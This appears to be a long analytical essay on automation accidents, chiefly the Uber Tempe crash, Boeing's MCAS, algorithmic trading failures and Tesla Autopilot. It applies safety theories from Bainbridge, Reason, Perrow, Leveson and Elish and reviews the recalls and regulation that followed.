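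In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the undersea cables through which Tyler monitored its trading in the United States. The trading system could keep trading because it ran on a computer beside the exchange's machines in Illinois. The head of trading switched to a slower monitoring tool supplied by the exchange, decided it was not good enough and used the kill switch. The firm had lost no money and had no sign that its models were malfunctioning, but it stopped trading because it could no longer monitor them properly. Knight's staff, by contrast, left a router connected while it was sending orders they could not explain.

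Tyler's response still took almost 30 minutes, which would have cost about $300 million at Knight's average rate of loss. Staff would probably have moved faster if the models had been losing money, but a firm cannot rely on a meeting to stop programs that trade in millionths of a second.

The following year Tyler hired a law firm to help it rehearse a disaster. In the exercise, several of Tyler's trading strategies interacted badly and set off a market panic while its normal monitoring was broken. Staff then had to justify their decisions to lawyers playing regulators. Tyler deliberately included a failure of equipment its staff would rely on, whereas Boeing had left the confusing alarms out of its simulator test of MCAS. Tyler strengthened some of its monitoring afterwards.

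Tyler is probably more careful than most of its competitors, and its managers wanted outsiders to know it. They let the researchers name the firm and hoped to set a standard for the industry. Min and Borch checked managers' statements against documents and other employees' accounts, which makes it less likely that managers deliberately made the firm look better than it was. The case is good evidence that a trading firm can work this way, but only weak evidence that most do.

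### Risk between careful firms

Delayed price data triggered some of the automatic pauses that left the market short of buyers in the flash crash. Many trading firms compare a fast price feed bought directly from an exchange with a slower public feed that combines prices from several exchanges. If the two disagree, the fast feed may be wrong, so it is prudent to stop trading.

On the day of the crash, the New York Stock Exchange's direct feed ran an average of 0.008 seconds late, while its public data on some stocks ran more than 20 seconds late. Automated checks at many firms detected the mismatch and paused the firms' trading. The official report concluded that these pauses did not play a dominant role, but Min and Borch cite later researchers who consider the late data a critical part of the crash.

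A firm that ignored the mismatch might have traded on false prices, and it could not know how many other firms were about to leave the market. Interviews at one company can establish why its rule was sensible, but finding out what happens when many companies apply their rules at once requires comparing those rules.

### What is lost when the people leave

The New York Stock Exchange once relied on specialists, floor traders who had a duty to buy when prices fell and sell when they rose. A few still worked there in 2010 and reduced some of the turmoil during the flash crash, according to research that Min and Borch cite. Automation had replaced most of the others, and the duty had largely disappeared. The London Stock Exchange's standard agreement, for example, required firms that had agreed to quote prices for derivatives to be present for only half of a normal trading day. An exchange could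 impose a stricter duty on a computer program's owner, so the specialists' obligation may have mattered more than their human judgement. Specialists had also sometimes abused their position.

Removing a safety driver means losing someone who can correct the car and later describe what it did. Better software can do the correcting, and Waymo's low injury rate without safety drivers is strong evidence that people in the front seat are not always necessary. The driver's account is harder to replace, because remote staff mostly see only the situations the software refers to them. In Austin, the school district had to use its own bus cameras to supply much of the evidence of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses.

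## Theories of why such accidents happen

Safety drivers, pilots and traders worked with very different machines, but their failures have a lot in common. Since the early 1980s, psychologists, sociologists and engineers have proposed general explanations for such accidents, drawing mostly on nuclear power, chemical plants and aviation. Applied to the Tempe crash, they point to different causes and sometimes imply opposite remedies.

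### What automation leaves for people to do

The earliest of these explanations comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people to do whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge gave several reasons why this is harder than the original job:

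- Manual skills fade without use, but the operator needs more skill than usual in a takeover because something has already gone wrong.
- People who control a plant by hand build up a picture of what it is doing. Some came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get this picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly does not have it.
- Even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour without their attention failing.
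- A computer may decide faster and use more information than a person can, so the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

Managers often try to keep operators attentive by having them fill in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

This paper described the weak point in Uber's arrangement 35 years before the Tempe crash, but its details fit Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, less well. She needed little special skill to brake for a pedestrian, and she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Her longest glance away from the road came about 15 minutes after the car entered public roads, well within the half-hour limit. The phone she had placed in the console explains that glance better than the length of time she had been monitoring the car.

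Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but Uber's software changed its label for the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, several times without alerting the driver. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Uber instead relied on the driver in the most urgent situations.

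Bainbridge also recommended that operators regularly take manual control or practise on a simulator, and thought the most successful automation might need the most investment in training. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to safety engineering in general, which tends to treat variation in how people work as a fault to remove. It argues instead that training, procedures and automation would rarely succeed if people did not adapt them to circumstances. Uber's drivers routinely met jaywalkers and presumably made up for software that was not designed to handle them.

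### Layers of defence

In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, the British psychologist James Reason described safety as a series of imperfect defences. He compared them to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures by people at the front line, such as a driver looking at a phone. Others are latent conditions, which managers and designers create long before an accident.

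A second layer of protection can help a lot even if it is unreliable. If a colleague had looked away as often as Vasquez did, 34 percent of the time, and independently of her, both would have been looking away 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12 percent, of the time. But real colleagues affect each other's attention. The colleague might have discouraged her from using the phone, or the two might have distracted each other or each relied on the other to watch.

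The NTSB used a similar idea when it criticised Uber for removing "layers of safety redundancy", including the Volvo's automatic braking and the second person in the car. Without those layers, one person's lapse could be enough to cause a death. The board added that the effect of removing one layer depends on what the others can do. Each removal could therefore look reasonable to a manager who assumed that the remaining layers worked. Reason's model does not establish how many layers are enough, and it explains less about why a company would keep removing them.

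### Drift under cost pressure

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tried to explain why organisations give up their safety margins. He pictured everyday work as taking place inside three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes bankrupt; beyond the second, its staff have more work than they can accept; and beyond the third, its operations are no longer safe. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, which both move the organisation towards the third boundary. People often cannot see that boundary until they cross it, and each step that causes no accident makes the next step seem safe.

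Uber's move to a single safety driver fits this account. It let the company run more cars, and about five months passed without a disaster. The company also let enforcement of its rules weaken. Its policy called for drug tests before employment, at random and after crashes, but the NTSB found that Vasquez had never taken one, even after Herzberg's death. The board found no sign that drugs or fatigue had impaired her, so the missing tests did not cause the crash, but they are evidence about the company's habits.

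Other weaknesses do not look like drift. Uber apparently started without a safety department or software that allowed for jaywalkers, as the NTSB did not describe the company having either and then losing it. A new company can begin on the unsafe side of the boundary without having drifted across it.

Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns would work for long, because the pressures remain when a campaign ends. He preferred to make the boundary visible and help people learn to recognise it. Uber could have done this with the cameras it already had, for example by counting long glances away from the road each week.

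### Complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the accident. Early on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and let water drain away. Backup water could not get through because workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and the control room had no indicator for those valves. The operators wrongly thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted.

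Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties of systems. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not expect and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling leaves people too little time to intervene, because processes cannot be delayed, their steps have a fixed order, and there is little slack or room to improvise.

Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, such as a nuclear plant, will eventually have an accident in which small failures combine. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, although they may be rare. A university, by contrast, is complex but loosely coupled, because its departments affect one another in unexpected ways but a cancelled lecture can be rescheduled. A dam is tightly coupled but simpler, since engineers can usually foresee how its parts interact.

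Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. Complex systems need people on the spot who are free to investigate, while tightly coupled systems need immediate responses decided in advance. He thought no organisation could fully do both. He recommended abandoning nuclear power but thought people could tolerate and improve aviation.

Uber's software had some of this complexity. Its rules for relabelled objects and for unidentified objects might each have caused little trouble alone, but together they helped to hide the movement of a person whose label kept changing. But Perrow distinguished accidents caused by unexpected interactions from the much more common kind, in which failures follow a foreseeable sequence. The Tempe crash is closer to the common kind, since distracted drivers and jaywalkers are familiar hazards. A car can also usually stop, unlike an airliner in flight.

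The 2010 flash crash is a better example of a normal accident than Knight Capital's failure, because programs that mostly worked as their owners intended combined to cause a collapse within minutes. Knight Capital's router was tightly coupled to the market, but its staff could have disconnected it at any point, a simple remedy that Three Mile Island's operators did not have.

### Organisations that manage dangerous systems safely

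Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, doubted that serious accidents were unavoidable. In the 1980s they began studying US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which all had good safety records and which they called high-reliability organisations. Staff trained constantly, checked one another's work and could report their own mistakes without expecting punishment. The carriers dealt with Perrow's conflict over authority by keeping a strict hierarchy for routine work but deferring in an emergency to whoever knew most, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

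Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of dangerous near misses, some involving the safety systems themselves, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war had seemed to support the optimists. The Berkeley studies chose organisations because of their good records. To conclude that these organisations' habits made the difference, researchers would need to check whether organisations that had accidents had the same habits. A navy can also keep up constant training more easily than a company under pressure from competitors.

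Uber's test division had few of these habits. It encouraged drivers to report violations by colleagues, but it rarely looked for problems itself. According to the NTSB, it gave performance awards, including one to Vasquez, for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. A company trying to be highly reliable would also have measured whether its drivers watched the road.

### Leveson's method applied to Tempe

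Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarises her approach. She argues that reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. The Tempe crash illustrates that they are not sufficient, because Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip and the car's brakes worked.

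The analyst first identifies the loss to prevent, here a test car killing or injuring someone, and then the hazard, a state of the system that leads to that loss under worst-case conditions. For Tempe, a reasonable choice of hazard is a moving car that neither the software nor the driver is ready to stop in time. The worst-case conditions include Herzberg crossing at night, away from a crosswalk and possibly impaired by drugs. Uber could not control who entered the road, but it could make sure the car was ready to stop.

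The resulting safety constraint is that whenever the car moves under automated control, somebody or something able to stop it must be monitoring the road ahead. Analysts then use the control structure to identify who could enforce the constraint and what information they had.

| Controller | What it controlled | Means of control | Information it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Developers across the country | Vehicle standards, with none for automated driving, and voluntary guidance | Voluntary safety reports that it did not evaluate |
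| Arizona | Tests on its roads | Governor's orders | No application or safety plan from Uber |
| Uber's managers | Software, cars and staffing | Design decisions and company policies | Crash records and a few checks on drivers |
| Uber's 16 supervisors in Tempe | 254 safety drivers | Supervision and discipline | Reports from colleagues, and recordings they rarely watched |
| Safety driver | The car, after taking over | Brakes, steering and a switch to disengage the software | The view ahead, the tablet and audible alerts |
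| Driving software | The car | Brakes, steering and throttle | Cameras, radar and lidar |

Federal and state regulators both had poor information. Many of the voluntary reports sent to NHTSA contained no meaningful safety or technical information, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. Arizona required written statements for tests with nobody in the car, but had no process for checking even those.

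Leveson's method then looks for four kinds of unsafe control action. The crash contained all of them, both in the car and in the organisations around it:

| Kind of unsafe action | In the car | In the organisations |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | Software did not brake when moderate braking would have been enough | Arizona did not ask for a plan to manage inattentive drivers |
| An action creates danger | Software planned to pass to the right of a person who was walking to the right | Uber switched off the Volvo's emergency braking |
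| An action comes at the wrong time | Alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact; driver braked 0.7 seconds after it | Supervisors usually checked recordings only after a reported violation |
| An action lasts too long or stops too soon | Software held back braking for a full second | Uber withdrew the second person while the software still needed close supervision |

The last step is to ask why each controller acted as it did. Dobbe lists four conditions for control: a goal, the power to affect the system, a way to observe it, and a correct model of how it behaves. Vasquez had the goal and could use the brakes. She could also have seen Herzberg, but she could not see that the software had detected an emergency and was delaying its response. Uber had designed this one-second delay partly to give her time to take over, so the design depended on her to act while she was relying on the software.

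Supervisors had a similar problem, because they relied partly on drivers to report one another and nobody had ever reported Vasquez. When Uber removed the second person from the car, it also removed the witness most likely to report her. In Reason's model this is one lost layer, but in the control analysis Uber also lost some of its information about whether the remaining layer was working.

The analysis leads to specific remedies. The car could alert the driver whenever it holds back emergency braking, and supervisors could receive an automatic report when a driver looks away for too long. Before removing a safeguard, managers could check what information they would lose with it. The method alone does not rank these remedies, and an analyst can keep adding controllers, such as investors and legislators. The tables are also much easier to fill in after a crash than before one. A harder test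 would be to give Uber's plans from early 2018 to engineers who did not know the outcome and see which of these gaps they found.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Elish named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, an operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

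Three Mile Island is one of Elish's main cases. Within two weeks of the meltdown, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it mainly on human error. A presidential commission later criticised the plant's management and control room, but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. After the BEA's report on Air France 447, American news outlets similarly focused on the pilots, although the report also covered their training and the information the aircraft gave them.

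Elish argues that certification encourages blaming the pilot. Regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, and no certificate covers how the pilot and autopilot work together. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot seems to have failed. The Tempe crash was similar because the software followed its design and reported no fault. Within days, the city's police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault.

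Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its display indicated that it had not delivered a dose, so technicians repeated the treatment. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and because the technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain.

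Some operators are at fault, and Elish accepts that those at Three Mile Island helped to cause the accident and made it worse. But her idea could excuse almost anyone unless "limited control" is clearly defined. A fair test would be whether the person had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm, and whether most trained people would have done so in the same conditions. The Therac-25 technicians lacked the information. The Air France copilots had some of it, but it was confusing and they had little time.

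Vasquez had working brakes and a clear view, was forbidden to use her phone, and probably would have had enough time to respond if she had been watching. She therefore had considerable control over whether the car hit Herzberg. The concept of a moral crumple zone describes well her position as the only effective safeguard, a decision over which she had almost no control, but it does not remove her responsibility for the collision.

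### Whether normal accident theory can be refuted

Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable in some systems is hard to disprove. A meltdown at a nuclear plant seems to confirm it, but 40 years of safe operation doesn't refute it, because the accident may still be to come. Any constant risk above zero also makes an accident inevitable eventually. A system with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year has a 63 percent chance of at least one in a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), whether or not it is complex or tightly coupled.

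Normal accident theory makes a stronger claim if it predicts which systems will have more accidents caused by unexpected interactions. To test this, researchers could ask engineers to rate systems for complexity and coupling without seeing their accident records, then compare the rates of such accidents. If systems rated high on both had no more of them than others with similar hazards and safety budgets, that would be evidence against the theory. Andrew Hopkins, in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), criticised Perrow for defining complexity and coupling too vaguely for such a test. He also pointed out that few accidents fit the theory, since most disasters have more ordinary causes.

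Airliners became more complex over several generations while their rate of fatal accidents fell, which is some evidence against a pessimistic reading of Perrow's theory. Perrow can reply that he expected aviation to improve, partly because the industry learns from frequent flights and well-investigated crashes. That is reasonable, but it implies that the ability to learn matters at least as much as complexity and coupling, which is close to what the Berkeley researchers argued.

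### Responsibility and hindsight

If an accident has dozens of causes, each person involved can blame somebody else. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands", and Elish notes that Nissenbaum used the Therac-25 as an example. System explanations can make the problem worse if they stop at a vague phrase such as "the culture failed". The Tempe control structure avoids this by assigning specific decisions to specific controllers. Uber's managers could have kept the second operator in the car, and Arizona could have asked for a safety plan, regardless of what Vasquez did with her phone.

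The NTSB's handling of the case shows how explanation and blame can differ. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, but the board voted 3–0 to name the driver's inattention as the probable cause, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Leveson would object even to describing the accident as a chain, because a sequence of events draws attention to the last person in it and leaves out conditions that were present throughout.

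The more serious objection is that hindsight can make any organisation look negligent. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out rated that outcome as more likely than people who did not know. Dobbe notes that the same bias leads investigators to ask what an operator did wrong instead of what made sense to the operator at the time. Judging companies requires the same caution, because inspectors who examined any firm with 1,000 employees as thoroughly as Uber's test division would probably find rules that staff ignored and checks that nobody carried out.

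One way to separate hindsight from real negligence is to ask whether the company had warning of the problem before the accident. Uber trained its drivers to expect jaywalkers and had caught 18 of them using phones, and research on automation complacency was decades old. It could have known before anyone died that a lone driver might miss a pedestrian. But few people would have predicted the exact sequence of changing labels, so it would be unfair to blame managers for not foreseeing it.

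The NTSB did not compare Uber with other companies testing automated cars, so its investigation cannot show whether those without a fatal crash had fewer weaknesses. If most of them had the same weaknesses, Uber may have been unlucky as well as careless, and regulators would have even more reason to set rules for the whole industry.

### Where the remedies conflict

Reason's model favours adding safeguards, while Perrow warned that each new safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. Uber faced this problem because the Volvo's automatic braking could conflict with Uber's own system. Leaving both systems on without further work might have caused new failures, but switching one off removed a defence. Uber and Volvo later resolved the conflict by changing the radar frequencies and deciding when each system had priority. A company can sometimes add a safeguard without creating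 a dangerous interaction, but only if it does the engineering needed to make the systems work together.

A lower speed would have avoided the choice. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph but only 9 metres from 25 mph. Driving slowly adds no component that could fail, and it gives both the software and the driver more time. This loosens the coupling and makes the existing layers more effective. However, engineers learn less about how the car handles faster roads.

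The theories also differ on the role people should play in preventing accidents. An engineer who follows Reason might add a second safety driver, but Bainbridge would warn that a person watching a reliable machine is a weak defence, and a second bored person may not help much. The Berkeley researchers would give the people in the car more authority to stop a test, whereas Perrow would expect a response within seconds to depend on rules set in advance. Automatic braking is better for an emergency as short as the one in Tempe. People are more useful when there is time to think, such as when a driver notices that the software keeps misreading pedestrians and asks the company to stop the tests.

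## What happened after the fixes

The theories recommend different remedies, and companies and regulators have now tried many of them. The results are only a partial test of each theory, because companies often change several things at once and tend to act after a run of failures, when the following year would probably have been better anyway.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside 489 because it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the other 467 into three types. The table compares these crashes with the first 20 the agency found in cars that had received Tesla's recall update.

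| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the update |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

In the first group, NHTSA counted only crashes that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. The last group involved mode confusion. Moving the wheel could switch off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on, and the driver might not realise that the car had stopped steering itself.

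At least 13 of the earlier crashes were fatal. NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design, which encouraged drivers to trust the system by doing much of the driving and being easy to switch on, but only weakly checked that they were paying attention.

Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023 for about two million cars. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes five changes, all made by software:

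- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the control. With this setting, overriding the steering also switched off the cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.
- The car checked attention more strictly as it approached traffic controls off the highway.
- It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on.
- Drivers lost Autopilot for a week after the system had forced it off three or five times, depending on whether a cabin camera was available.
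- On the Model 3 and Model Y, attention alerts became larger and moved higher on the screen.

The NTSB had asked carmakers to restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for, but Tesla still let people use Autopilot off the highway.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query to find out whether the update had worked. The types of crash had barely changed. The update mostly targeted inattention and mode confusion, so if it had worked well, crashes on slippery roads should have become a larger share. Twenty crashes are too few to show whether this happened, since the true share of slippery-road crashes could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent. Tesla had also released an update to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, which could have kept that share down.

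NHTSA had more direct reasons to doubt the update. The single-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could reverse it even while moving. Testers who covered the cabin camera found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new monitoring since releasing it.

Crash rates per mile would be much better evidence, and NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update. NHTSA later extended the deadline for Tesla's remaining answers to August 28, 2024. It does not appear to have published a conclusion in the two years since.

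In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson described three more fatal US crashes in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*). The federal records are redacted, so outsiders can learn little about what the software did or whether the recall made any difference.

### The Full Self-Driving investigations

In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It added software to detect when conditions such as glare or fog had degraded the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which this safeguard may have failed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility or alert the driver until immediately before impact. In several crashes, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected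 it.

The fatal crash happened in November 2023, but Tesla did not report it under the crash-reporting order until 27 June 2024. It began developing an update the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that it had been unable to identify crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labelling. The agency suspects that some crashes went unreported, which would make any later fall in the number of reported crashes hard to trust.

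In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. This step typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. On 2 July the agency asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode and for material about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a drawback to removing radar, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) does not include the document's contents.

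A separate investigation concerns Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road while using Full Self-Driving. It covers 2.9 million vehicles, and by December 2025 NHTSA was examining 62 complaints, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026).

Repeated complaints do not always lead to a recall. After hundreds of reports of Teslas braking for no apparent reason, NHTSA investigated 695,000 cars. It closed the inquiry in July 2026, saying the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

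### The redesigned MCAS

Boeing changed MCAS in three main ways before the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020:

- MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, it stays off for the rest of the flight.
- It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high.
- It cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract by pulling on the column.

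The faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 20 degrees too high, so the first change alone would have kept MCAS off. The crew would still have had a vibrating control column and false speed readings, but nothing would have kept pushing the nose down. Engineers can check a redesign against recorded accidents in this way.

The MAX had no fatal crash in its first five years back in service. For a rough comparison, 1,000 aircraft making four flights a day each would make about 1.5 million flights a year. At the earlier rate of about four fatal crashes per million flights, that fleet would have about six a year. Even at 0.5 per million, the bottom of the uncertainty interval, it would have only about a 3 percent chance of going five years without one. The improvement is therefore probably real. But the safety record doesn't show how much of it came from the redesign, because every MAX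 pilot also had to complete simulator training before flying it again, and by then pilots everywhere had heard of MCAS.

Congress also tried to fix the approval process. A law passed in December 2020 required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about systems like MCAS. It also gave the agency more control over company employees who check designs on its behalf, and set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. An expert panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against these employees.

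In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX because workers had failed to refit its bolts in the factory. This factory error is a poor test of this reform, but it suggests that Boeing's safety problems went beyond the design approvals that the law mainly addressed.

The law also barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts. Boeing objected that two MAX versions still awaiting approval would then have different alerts from the versions already flying, which could confuse pilots who switched between them. Congress lifted the deadline but required further safeguards against false sensor readings.

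### Limits on automated trading

US regulators adopted the market access rule in 2010 and required brokers to comply from July 2011, a year before Knight Capital's router failed. Knight still lacked an automatic limit on its total position, which could have contained the loss. Its case therefore provides little evidence about whether the required controls work, but it shows that a firm can lack them despite the rule.

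A firm can also have a control that does almost nothing. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million for setting its order limits too high. In one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the firm allowed single orders of up to five million shares.

After the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges introduced price bands for individual shares. For a large company, the band usually runs from 5 percent below to 5 percent above the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

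The bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening. They triggered 1,278 halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single share. The halts stopped some trades at extreme prices. They also left traders without current prices for some of the shares inside the funds. This made the funds harder to value, so fewer traders were willing to make the trades that would correct their prices. Some securities reopened and then halted again, even when their prices were recovering.

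Exchanges later changed how halted securities reopen. But a safeguard is another component that can fail, as Perrow warned. In June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes the price bands led to halts in dozens of shares, and Berkshire Hathaway's most expensive shares briefly appeared to lose more than 99 percent of their value.

In August 2025 the UK regulator, the FCA, reported that the algorithmic trading firms it had reviewed had generally improved their controls since 2018. It also found that some firms still had compliance staff who knew too little about the technology to challenge the people running the algorithms. A review of firms' controls cannot establish that fewer faulty orders reach the market.

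### The NTSB's recommendations after Tempe

The NTSB (2019) made six recommendations about testing automated cars after the Uber crash:

| Recipient | Recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from every company that tests | Refused in March 2020; no closure listed |
| NHTSA | Evaluate these reports, including how companies monitor safety drivers | Refused in March 2020; no closure listed |
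| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crashes and inattentive operators | No closure listed |
| Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | No closure listed |
| Association of state motor vehicle administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both measures | Closed in December 2020 |
| Uber | Finish introducing a safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

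NHTSA (2020) argued that developers did not agree on how to judge such reports, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest route to transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider when there was more agreement. It is hard to grade a car's software without agreed measures. But the NTSB had also wanted NHTSA to check whether companies monitored their safety drivers adequately, and NHTSA could have asked companies about that without waiting for agreement.

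Federal agencies must answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing. Many of their refusals concern cost, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Committee Looks at Federal Roles in AV Safety*. Regulators must weigh a safety rule's costs against its benefits, but the NTSB does not have to do this for its recommendations.

Closing a recommendation does not prove that testing became safer. The association only had to inform and encourage the states, and the NTSB still lists many states as having no specific requirements. By the time the NTSB closed its recommendation to Uber, another developer had bought Uber's test division.

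The NTSB had more success with its request that NHTSA investigate whether foreseeable misuse made Autopilot unsafe. NHTSA (2020) first responded by stressing that such systems need an attentive driver. It later investigated almost exactly this question, and that investigation led to the 2023 recall.

Ford's BlueCruise monitors drivers with cameras instead of steering-wheel checks, which addressed another NTSB concern, but the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two gaps. A brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could look away repeatedly without triggering it, as long as each look away was short. The camera also could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one watching a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB concluded that even an updated version of BlueCruise would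 not have prevented the two fatal crashes, according to CBT News, a trade publication for car dealers.

### Binding rules in late 2026

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver assistance or for the cameras that monitor drivers. It also has no federal risk-management requirements for companies testing automated cars on public roads, as NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* notes. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards.

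Tesla began commercial Cybercab service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with cars that have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had certified that the cars met every applicable federal safety standard, and NHTSA opened an audit of the evidence for that certification the day service began. The audit covers whether Tesla had decided that some standards did not apply, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, instead obtained an exemption in August for its cars, which also lack driver controls. NHTSA is rewriting standards for parts such as brake pedals and mirrors to remove "unnecessary barriers" to such vehicles, the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* reports. These changes would settle what equipment a robotaxi needs without setting how safely its software must drive.

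The United Kingdom chose to approve self-driving cars in advance. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires them to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a stricter standard than the average driver used for comparison in most robotaxi statistics. The law also makes a company, instead of the person in the seat, responsible for how the car drives itself, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there are no results to judge yet.

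China's government controls which models carmakers may sell, and in December 2025 it approved the country's first two Level 3 cars for limited use. After the Xiaomi crash in Tongling, officials told companies not to advertise driver assistance as autonomous driving. They also drafted a mandatory safety standard for driver assistance, which they planned to introduce in January 2027.

The UN's vehicle forum writes regulations that bind only the countries that apply them, and the United States does not. One has covered Level 3 lane-keeping since 2021, and another has required driver-assistance systems to monitor drivers' attention since 2024. The forum planned to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving in 2026, which would require manufacturers to present a structured argument, with evidence, that their system is safe.

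### Which remedies have the best evidence

The design changes with the best evidence are those that stop a failure without relying on somebody to notice it. The new MCAS rules would have prevented the false activations, and the aircraft's later record is good. Crash statistics also support automatic emergency braking. But design changes can also fail to fix the problem, as when Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after a software recall.

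Warnings have a weaker record. The FAA's directive after the Lion Air crash did not prevent the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and many drivers in Volvo's track experiment hit the obstacle despite reminders. Warnings are quick and cheap to issue, so they are a sensible first step while engineers work on a better fix. They become a problem when a company relies on them instead of a better fix, as Tesla largely did in its Autopilot recall.

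The effect of training is harder to judge. It helped the drivers in DeGuzman's study with the failures they had learned to expect. For the MAX, the effect of the new training is hard to separate from that of the new software, because no regulator could reasonably have withheld one to measure the other.

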